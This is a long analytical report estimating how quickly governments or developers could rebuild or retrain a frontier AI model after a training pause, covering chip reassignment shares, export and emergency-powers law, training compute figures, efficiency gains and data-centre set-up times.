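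Their future is also in doubt. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced American chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Malaysian arrangement would exceed that more than a hundredfold. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

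The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see in a feed or a shop, but the exemption may no longer apply if the chips running them are reassigned. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when their use changes. Chips that ByteDance rents to run TikTok's feed would therefore probably need a licence to train a frontier model.

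### What the chips are doing now

Estimating the reassigned share, f, requires splitting the working stock (16 million H100e at the end of 2025) by use. Each use's share is rounded to the nearest 10% because the evidence does not support more precision.

Developers' research and training chips make up about 20% of the total. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the other four developers did the same, research and training took about 3 million of the five developers' combined 6.1 million H100e. Reassigning these chips would delay the experiments that use most of their capacity but would not cut off any customers. Each developer runs both kinds of work itself, so it could free the chips within days.

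The developers' inference, also about 20%, would cost far more to interrupt. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the start of 2026 and reportedly at nearly $45 billion by May. A ten-week halt to all its services would have cost about $1.7 billion at the first rate and $8.7 billion at the second. A developer would more likely reassign only part of this capacity, for instance by restricting free users or serving smaller models. The software can be stopped quickly, but making the decision and dealing with commitments to business customers might take a few weeks.

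Advertising and recommendation systems use perhaps 10% of the total. Epoch AI cites estimates that Meta divided its chips about equally between these systems and frontier AI in mid-2025, with about a million H100e going to advertising and recommendations. Google was using around 4 million H100e, about half of them for its cloud business. Even if DeepMind's 1.6 million all came from the other half, at least 0.4 million would remain for Google's own products. The true figure could be much higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* could not rank cloud rental, internal AI labs and product features by size at the big companies. Reassigning these chips would make feeds and advertisements less effective and cost the companies revenue. A parent company can make that choice by itself, probably within weeks. Meta may already have done so in part, since it prioritized frontier AI in late 2025.

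The remaining chips, about half the stock, mostly serve cloud customers. They include chips used by smaller AI developers, companies running open models, makers of image and speech systems, and biology researchers, as well as most chips in China. They also include the chips on which Microsoft and other cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. OpenAI shares the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Losing this half would disrupt thousands of organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

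Cloud capacity is also the slowest part to free, because reserved capacity may not be available until a contract ends, months or years later. Unsold capacity is available at once, but there was little of it in 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%.

### Low, middle and high values

Nobody has measured how much of each part an owner or a government would reassign. The fractions in this table and the 20/20/10/50 split beneath them are assumptions.

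| Present use | Share of working stock | Fraction moved: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' research and training | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Developers' inference | 20% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Advertising and recommendation | 10% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Cloud customers and everyone else | 50% | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| **Reassigned share of the whole stock** | | **10%** | **25%** | **60%** |

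In the low case, developers keep their products running and continue half of their research. In the middle case, the rebuild is each company's first priority, but nobody breaks a contract. The high case requires government compulsion. It is well below 100% because a government would keep some services running, including those it uses itself, and because some chips are too old or too specialised to train a large model.

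An agreement that banned frontier training for several years would itself change the split, because developers would have less use for research chips and would probably sell more inference. If half of the research chips moved to inference, research would fall to 10% of the stock and inference would rise to 30%. The low estimate of the reassignable share would then drop from 10% to 5% and the middle one from 25% to 20%, but the high one only from 60% to 58%. The choice of split therefore matters most when companies are unwilling to interrupt their services.

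The chips would also become available at different times. In a six-week rebuild, research chips could be used from the first week, but cloud capacity freed in the fifth week would add little. The lower half of the range is therefore the safer estimate for short rebuilds.

The next table applies the same fractions to single parties, scaled by each party's share of the world stock. It assumes the United States and China each have the world's mix of uses. OpenAI uses its chips only for research and inference, so only the first two rows of the previous table apply to it.

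| Party | Share of working stock | f, low | f, middle | f, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world, pooled | 100% | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Chips in the United States | 72% | 7% | 18% | 43% |
| Chips in China | 10% | 1% | 2.5% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 11% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The American row is probably too low, because the five best-supplied developers are all American and their chips are the easiest to reassign. OpenAI and China have about the same number of chips, but OpenAI's figure is higher in every case because the table assumes that it has no outside customers to protect and that China has the world's usual share of them. A determined Chinese government might reassign more than 60% of its chips, in which case the Chinese row is also too low.

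### Contracts and legal powers

A developer can usually move its rented chips from inference to research without anyone's permission, since it has already paid for the capacity. A cloud company can't lawfully take back chips that a customer has reserved, but it can wait for contracts to end or pay customers to leave early. Companies can also trade capacity, as when SpaceXAI leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. These voluntary moves support the low and middle values, but the high value depends on what a government can order.

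In the United States, the obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require a company to put a contract he considers necessary for national defence ahead of its other work. For example, the government could sign a contract for computing time with Microsoft, which would have to fill it before serving other customers. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities directly, which could mean setting aside part of the country's data-centre capacity. The Act shields companies from damages when obeying an order makes them break another contract. This protection matters most for the half of the chip stock that serves cloud customers, where contracts are the main obstacle.

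Before using the Act to control the civilian supply of a material, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so an order could move chips but not assign engineers to the rebuild. Congress must periodically renew the main powers, so an estimate for a future year can't assume they will be in force. Ordering computing time on this scale would be an unusual use of the Act, and lawsuits could use up some of the weeks the order was meant to save.

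China's government relies more on instructions to companies. Tom's Hardware reports that it has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres (*China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*) and told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations (*Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). An order to stop serving customers and train a model would go further than these instructions, which cover which chips companies use and where. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, after it declares a mobilisation. The government might not want to declare one if it had merely withdrawn from an agreement.

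The main legal limit on a Chinese rebuild is where the chips are. Beijing can direct the use of chips in China, but smuggled ones may be scattered among many buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 at a time, and would be hard to gather. Beijing can also press ByteDance to reassign the chips it rents in Malaysia, but those are subject to Malaysian law and, since November, to an American licensing rule. If Washington opposed the rebuild, China could lose access to them within months, so a cautious estimate of China's capacity leaves them out.

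## How much computing a rebuild needs

"Rebuilding a frontier model" could mean putting a stored model back into service, retraining a model whose weights no longer exist, or training a successor that goes beyond the old frontier. The computing needed, D in the formula, is close to zero for a restart, 10²⁷ FLOP or a few times that for retraining, and roughly ten times more for a successor. An estimate that doesn't specify which of these it covers can be off by more than any likely error in the chip count would cause.

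### When the weights survive

A model with ten trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up ten terabytes, about the capacity of one large hard drive. Restarting the model means copying its weights onto inference chips. This takes no training, so D is zero.

The developer may still want to update the model, since its training data doesn't cover later events. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing assumed that the various updates of GPT-4o took from 1% to 100% of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, 1% is 10²⁵ FLOP, which the toy case's million chips could perform in about seven hours. Customers can use the old version in the meantime.

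In the toy case, cutting the reassigned chips from a million to 100,000 lengthens a rebuild from 8 weeks to 45. If the weights are in storage, the same cut makes almost no difference, because the chips have no training to do. An estimate should therefore start with whether a stored copy exists, then consider the number of chips. An agreement that orders developers to destroy their weights affects whether a stored copy exists.

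A developer might also lose its finished model but keep the weights of an earlier version. Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Post-training then turns the resulting "base model" into a useful assistant, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. DeepSeek's R1, for example, is its V3 model with further training, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one. A developer that lost R1 but kept V3 would only have to repeat the post-training.

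How much computing a surviving base model saves depends on the model's age. Until about September 2024, developers typically put 100 times more computing into pre-training than into post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, a surviving base model would have saved about 99% of D. Post-training has grown very fast since then, so the saving for a 2026 model may be closer to half.

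### Estimating training computing from outside

Outsiders use the two methods introduced earlier to estimate how much computing went into training a closed model. One starts from the model's size and data, and the other from its chips and training time.

The computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can be estimated from its size and training data. Its 405 billion weights are public, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Llama 3's training data at about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per weight. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion and by 15 trillion gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵.

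OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size, so this estimate starts from the hardware used to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. The 25,000 A100s are therefore about 8,300 H100e, which have a combined peak of 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, they could do 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. At 30% utilisation that comes to 2.0 × 10²⁵, close to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ in Epoch's list, and at 40% it would be 2.7 × 10²⁵.

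When both kinds of evidence are missing, Epoch uses benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to the computing used in training for models where it knows both, then uses the curve to estimate the computing for a model where it knows only the scores. Epoch tested the method by leaving out known models one at a time, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

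Companies occasionally give information about how much computing they used for training. Anthropic said in a message reproduced by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch used the cost to estimate that training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

### The published series

| Model | Year | Training computing (FLOP) | Kind of estimate |
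|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Size and data |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models, which Epoch calls speculative |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest run on record when Epoch listed it |

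The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. When estimating OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two to nine times the listed value. Epoch says it has better evidence on GPT-4.5's chips and training time than on its FLOP, so the higher range deserves more weight.

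Training computing for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That trend follows the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computing. *Transformer* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A party rebuilding its old capability may therefore need much less computing than the largest run at the time.

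### What is public about 2026 models

No developer has published how much computing it used to train a closed frontier model released in 2026. The best available figure is nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10²⁷ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh cites it from a New York Times count based on Epoch's estimates.

According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days but doesn't give a source for that figure. Infobae gets its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion by multiplying the same chips and days by an hourly price, so the estimate isn't independent evidence.

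At 2.5 H100e per chip, OpenAI used about 250,000 H100e. Over 105 days, at 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, those chips would do 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits "nearly an octillion". If OpenAI trained on 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In either format, the run is 26 million H100e-days, so a million H100e would repeat it in 26 days. A rebuild estimate ultimately depends on how many chips the original developer used and for how long, with FLOP as an intermediate step in the calculation.

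An informal guess on a web forum, not based on any disclosure, puts Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's largest model, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone. Its author assumed 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, the same assumptions give 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 18 million H100e-days, which is less than the reports imply for Astra. The guess is only good enough to suggest an order of magnitude.

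On this evidence, 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable round figure for the final training run of a late-2026 frontier model, if the analyst also assumes 16-bit chip speeds and 40% utilisation.

### What the final run leaves out

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers run smaller experiments and rehearsals, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, describes these experiments as a way to be sure of the method before committing to a large run.

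Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the figures behind the earlier comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They use an earlier Epoch estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Final training runs took about $500 million of that, or 9.6%. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they use the spending disclosed when the companies went public in January 2026, which was $141 million and $216 million. They estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from the FLOP used, and found that these runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

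These figures are uncertain. About two-fifths of MiniMax's final-run spending comes from an estimate for one family of video models, and that estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million. OpenAI's total depends on Epoch's assumption that the cost of research computing is spread over two years. If it were spread over four, research and development would come to $7 billion and the final runs' share to about 7%.

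These shares imply that a developer's computing budget is 4 to 10 times the cost of its final runs. For a rebuild, spending is a more useful measure than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging, and idle chips are still unavailable for other work. Multiplying D by a ratio of spending accounts for that lost time.

A factor of ten would still be too high for most rebuilds, because OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for research into later models and for unsuccessful projects. A developer repeating its own run could skip most of that work, but it would still have to test its software on the chips it now has and perhaps restart a run that went wrong. There seems to be no published measurement of this smaller overhead, so doubling D is a guess.

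Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per FLOP than pre-training, because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts. This is inference, which uses a chip's peak speed less fully. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on the Chinese companies' chips and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one of pre-training. If half of a run's FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the run would take 1.5 times as long as one with the same FLOP spent entirely on pre-training. An estimate based on chips and days, like the one for Astra, already includes this effect if the reported days cover both stages.

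### Why GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was the better model, but Epoch thinks its final training run very likely used less computing than GPT-4.5's. The reason was a new kind of post-training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch estimates that it let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training buy the same performance as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind.

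OpenAI could have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more high-quality training tasks and more months, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Instead, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. A party rebuilding in a hurry would face the same choice and might well do the same.

The saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

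This saving also applies only once. The new method can reproduce GPT-4.5's abilities with a tenth as much computing. Astra's developers already had the method, so it would not reduce the computing needed to retrain Astra.

### How fast better methods lower the need

Algorithmic efficiency is improving, as GPT-5 illustrates. If it improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs an amount of computing D today will need D / gᵗ after t years. Estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

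The most familiar estimate, from earlier Epoch research, is that the computing a language model needs to predict text with a given accuracy falls by a factor of about 3 each year. This figure leaves out most gains from post-training, so it probably understates progress in models' overall usefulness.

Another estimate is that the computing needed for retraining falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, while at 50 a year's delay would cut retraining from a month of computing to less than a day.

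The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, is for catching up. It compares the computing used for the first model to reach a given benchmark score with the computing used for later models that match it. The estimate therefore reflects all the advantages of following, such as training on the leader's outputs or knowing which approach worked. The later models may also include small ones that do well on benchmarks but less well elsewhere.

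For a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of an agreement, the rates give the following.

| Yearly gain | D after one year (FLOP) | D after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²³ |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe because it would mean matching Astra with about a seventy-fifth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Catch-up rates probably hold for a year or so behind a moving frontier, then slow as the easy savings run out.

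There are further reasons to expect slower gains during an agreement. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and a training limit rules out the large ones. With no new frontier models, followers would also have nothing new to copy. But small experiments would continue unless the agreement stopped them too, so no gain at all is as unlikely as a 60-fold gain. A threefold gain per year seems sensible for a pause, and an analyst who wants to avoid overestimating the time a rebuild would take should also try sixfold.

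Epoch AI also reports that the price of using a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. That figure doesn't belong in D because it describes inference and partly reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins.

### Distillation and open models

A party that has lost its weights can avoid starting from scratch by training on another model's answers (distillation) or by building on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

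Distillation needs a teacher model that still runs, or a saved collection of its answers. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. At 2,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training data. Distillation on that scale can replace much of the expensive work of post-training, but hardly any pre-training.

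It can also hide part of D. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger one's training. For a rebuild, that depends on what survives. Retraining the smaller model takes little computing if the developer still has the data, but if both the data and the large model are gone, the developer may have to retrain the large model first.

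Every party could start from at least an open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. These models would be hard to withdraw under an agreement because so many people hold copies. A party could deploy one immediately and improve it with post-training, which would bring it close to the old frontier using a small fraction of 10²⁷ FLOP.

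An open model reduces the computing needed for a near-frontier model much more than for a true replacement. Developers usually begin a larger model with a new pre-training run, because a smaller model's weights don't carry over easily.

### Low, middle and high values

For a restart, the low and middle values are zero, and the high value of 10²⁵ FLOP allows for a modest update.

The retraining estimates start from a final training run of 10²⁷ operations. The low estimate assumes that a year of progress has made training three times as efficient and that the run works the first time. The middle estimate assumes no gain in efficiency and doubles the computing for the final run to cover tests and failures. The high estimate is four times the final run, close to MiniMax's ratio of total spending to spending on final runs. It applies to a group that has lost its notes or its engineers and must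 rediscover part of the method.

A successor one year ahead on Epoch's trend would need five times the compute of the old final run, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Infobae reports that Nvidia's Huang expects a similar increase, with the next training run using 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra used. The low value again assumes threefold efficiency gains and no overhead. Because a successor is new work, the middle value multiplies the final run by four to cover overhead, and the high value multiplies it by ten, which was OpenAI's ratio in 2024.

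| Target | Low D (FLOP) | Middle D (FLOP) | High D (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a stored model | 0 | 0 | 10²⁵ |
| Retraining a lost model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Training a successor | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The overhead multipliers are judgements, and the successor row is the least certain because OpenAI's ratio covers a whole year of research on many projects. If a base model survives, the retraining values fall by about half. All the values are for 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, and would double at the 8-bit speed.

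## From reassigned chips to a running training job

During training, each chip processes a share of the data, and every few seconds the chips combine their results and update the model's weights before any can continue. One slow, badly connected or broken chip therefore holds up the rest. A million H100e of reassigned chips, of several makes and spread over fifty buildings, would train a model much more slowly than a million H100e that one company had bought and wired together for training.

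### Utilisation in published runs

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model trained at 43% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed on 8,192 H100s and at 41% on 16,384. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 55% on 12,288 GPUs, about a third faster than standard software on the same job.

Those speeds apply only while the job is running, and jobs stop often. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. It still kept the job running more than 90% of the time. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours in total. At full speed, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 34% of that. So 40% of full speed is a fair estimate for a run that goes well, and 35% is safer for a whole project.

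An error in estimated utilisation often cancels out. The figure of 26 million H100e-days for GPT-6 Astra comes from counting chips and days, so it doesn't depend on how fast the chips ran. A difference in utilisation between OpenAI's cluster and the one doing the rebuild would still change the rebuild time.

Some analysts use "utilisation" for the share of chips that are in use at all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock from the demand for AI services. It assumes that 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million H100e. The 20% comes from the author's conversations and other people's ranges. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million. Epoch AI puts the average power use of large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity, which suggests that big sites, at least, are much busier. Idle chips could be used for a rebuild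 without interrupting anyone's work, but ChinaTalk's idle 80% includes chips in transit or not yet fully online, which don't belong in the installed stock.

### Mixed chips and chips bought for inference

Suppose a job uses 50,000 H100s and 50,000 B300s. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the nominal total is 175,000 H100e. If every chip gets the same work at each step, the B300s finish early and wait, and the job runs like 100,000 H100s, at 57% of its nominal speed. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but the two types also differ in memory and connections, so balancing the work takes time and rarely recovers all the lost speed. A developer in a hurry would probably keep each job to one chip family.

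Moving a training job between chip families is harder still. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends different training software for TPUs and GPUs, and warns that a model trained on one chip may not perform well on another without further work. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the computing power sold, so one job on Nvidia hardware could use at most that share. Other chips would still help, because a government pooling American chips could move some customers' work onto TPUs and free Nvidia chips for the run, if engineers had time to adapt the software.

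China would have more trouble. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus there contains two types of Huawei chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, but expects that developers can train on them at extra cost when they can't get Western ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. For a Chinese rebuild, the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training seems a better guide than 40%. At 25%, the computing takes 1.6 times as long as at 40%.

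Memory and network speed also limit a training job. A chip with a high peak speed doesn't help much if it is slow to fetch the numbers it has to multiply. Links between servers matter most when the reassigned chips were bought for inference. One large Nvidia server joins 72 chips, enough to hold a very large model and serve it to customers, so a site built for inference can use slower links between its servers. Pre-training needs fast links between thousands of servers, and buying and installing the switches and cables would take too long for a rebuild of a few weeks.

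Those chips would be more useful for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. The world's chips have improved faster at inference than their H100e count shows. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold. In agentic inference, the model carries out long tasks rather than answering single questions.

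The index behind the finding estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the world's capacity for this work but only 50% of its total peak speed. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore do 2.7 times as much of this work as other chips.

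Counting H100e therefore overstates the reinforcement learning time in a rebuild. For example, a run on a fixed share of the mid-2025 stock might have needed five weeks of pre-training and five of reinforcement learning. A year later, growth in peak speed alone would cut the ten weeks to 3.8. If reinforcement learning sped up 4.6-fold instead, the run would take 3.0 weeks. However, the index is calculated, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half its predicted speed. If older chips come closer to their predicted speeds, the true growth is below 4.6-fold.

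### The largest single sites

A developer can avoid most network problems by training at one site. The table shows the sites Epoch AI lists as the largest in late November 2026, with two Chinese sites included for comparison. The last column gives the time each site would need for 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of its 16-bit speed if the run used the whole site.

| Site | Main users | H100e | Days for 10²⁷ FLOP |
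|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 20 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 28 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 35 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 38 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 38 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei (January 2026) | Alibaba | 130,000 | 223 |
| Huawei Horinger | Not known | 81,000 | 357 |

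Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 4% of the 34 million H100e projected to be working at the end of September 2026. Reassigning 25% of the total, the middle estimate, would free 8.5 million H100e, nearly six times as many as Colossus 2 has. A pre-training run at one site could not use most of these chips. They can run experiments, produce artificial training data or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, since none of this requires constant communication between sites.

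The site figures are uncertain. Epoch AI usually infers a site's chips from its power capacity and from what its owner was buying at the time, and it expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. An earlier version of its list put Colossus 2 at only 1,112,000 H100e. A "site" can also be several buildings up to about 10 km apart, which may not be networked together. SpaceXAI would have to remove its tenants before using all of Colossus 2. With half the site, it would need 39 days.

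The largest site will probably have more computing power by the time any agreement ends. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its list of planned sites includes a Meta campus with 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

A run can also span several sites, though less efficiently, because the chips have to exchange results over long-distance links. A Chinese research network connecting 40 cities claims 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. At that rate, a 20-day run would take about ten hours longer. Introl is a vendor repeating the network's own claim, so 2% is best read as a lower bound on the loss. American companies have already trained frontier models across sites. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it had used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra,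 and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had done the same for GPT-4.5's pre-training. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry, citing Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples.

### The fixed time, step by step

Clearing existing work off the chips takes from days, for a developer's own experiments, to months, for reserved cloud capacity. Using more chips doesn't speed this up, and a plan that needs fewer can leave out those that take longest to clear.

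The evidence on how long network and software set-up takes comes from new hardware. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered equipment earning money, and by late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". Epoch AI allows three months to fit the servers in one of the finished buildings at Horinger. Reassigned chips already have power, cooling and some kind of network, so these times are upper limits unless the site needs rewiring. Two weeks seems reasonable for a developer returning to its own cluster, while a developer moving to an unfamiliar chip might need six weeks.

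**Test runs.** The one-week estimate is a guess because developers don't publish how long test runs take. Meta's interruptions show why the tests are needed. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour instead of every three hours, so engineers have to automate recovery before the full training run starts. Extra chips help a little by allowing more tests at once.

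**Pre-training** is the computing time in the formula, so it adds nothing to the fixed time. Extra chips shorten this stage more than any other, but only up to a point. Each update of the model's weights uses a batch of text. With more chips, the developer can process a bigger batch in the same time, which makes the update more reliable because the peculiarities of single passages average out. Once updates are reliable, a bigger batch hardly improves them, and the model still needs many updates, each starting from the result of the last.

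McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, fitted a simple rule to this:

updates needed = U × (1 + B* / B)

data processed = E × (1 + B / B*)

B is the batch size, and B* is a critical size that depends on the model and the task. U is the minimum number of updates that training could take, and E is the minimum amount of data. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum data. At four times that size, it takes 1.25 times the minimum updates but five times the minimum data. Using four times as many chips therefore shortens training by less than 40%.

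If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI ran about 250,000 H100e for around 105 days. Colossus 2 has 5.9 times as many, so division gives 18 days. The rule gives 22 days if OpenAI's batch was a twentieth of the critical size, and 35 days if it was a quarter. The 35-day run would use twice as many chip-days as the original. Both of the rule's estimates assume that each update takes as long as before. OpenAI hasn't published how its batch compared with the critical size. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical size grows as training proceeds, and that it ranges from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for an agent playing a video game. A frontier model can therefore probably use very large batches.

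The developer can also keep the batch size the same and split the batch among more chips, which shortens each update. Each chip then does less work between exchanges, so it spends a larger share of its time communicating. Meta did this when it doubled its chips, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. The loss would be larger at a million chips.

**Reinforcement learning.** This stage runs in rounds, and the developer updates the weights after each one. More chips allow more attempts per round but don't shorten a task that takes the model an hour, so 500 such rounds in sequence would take three weeks on any number of chips. Actual runs have been shorter. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 198 hours for a first model and 80 hours for R1 itself, under 12 days in total, each on only 512 chips. However, today's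 agentic tasks take longer than R1's mathematics and coding problems did.

**Safety testing.** The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models. More chips speed up automated tests, but not the work of people looking for dangerous behaviour. A party that has just left an agreement could skip testing, though one that wants to sell the model probably wouldn't.

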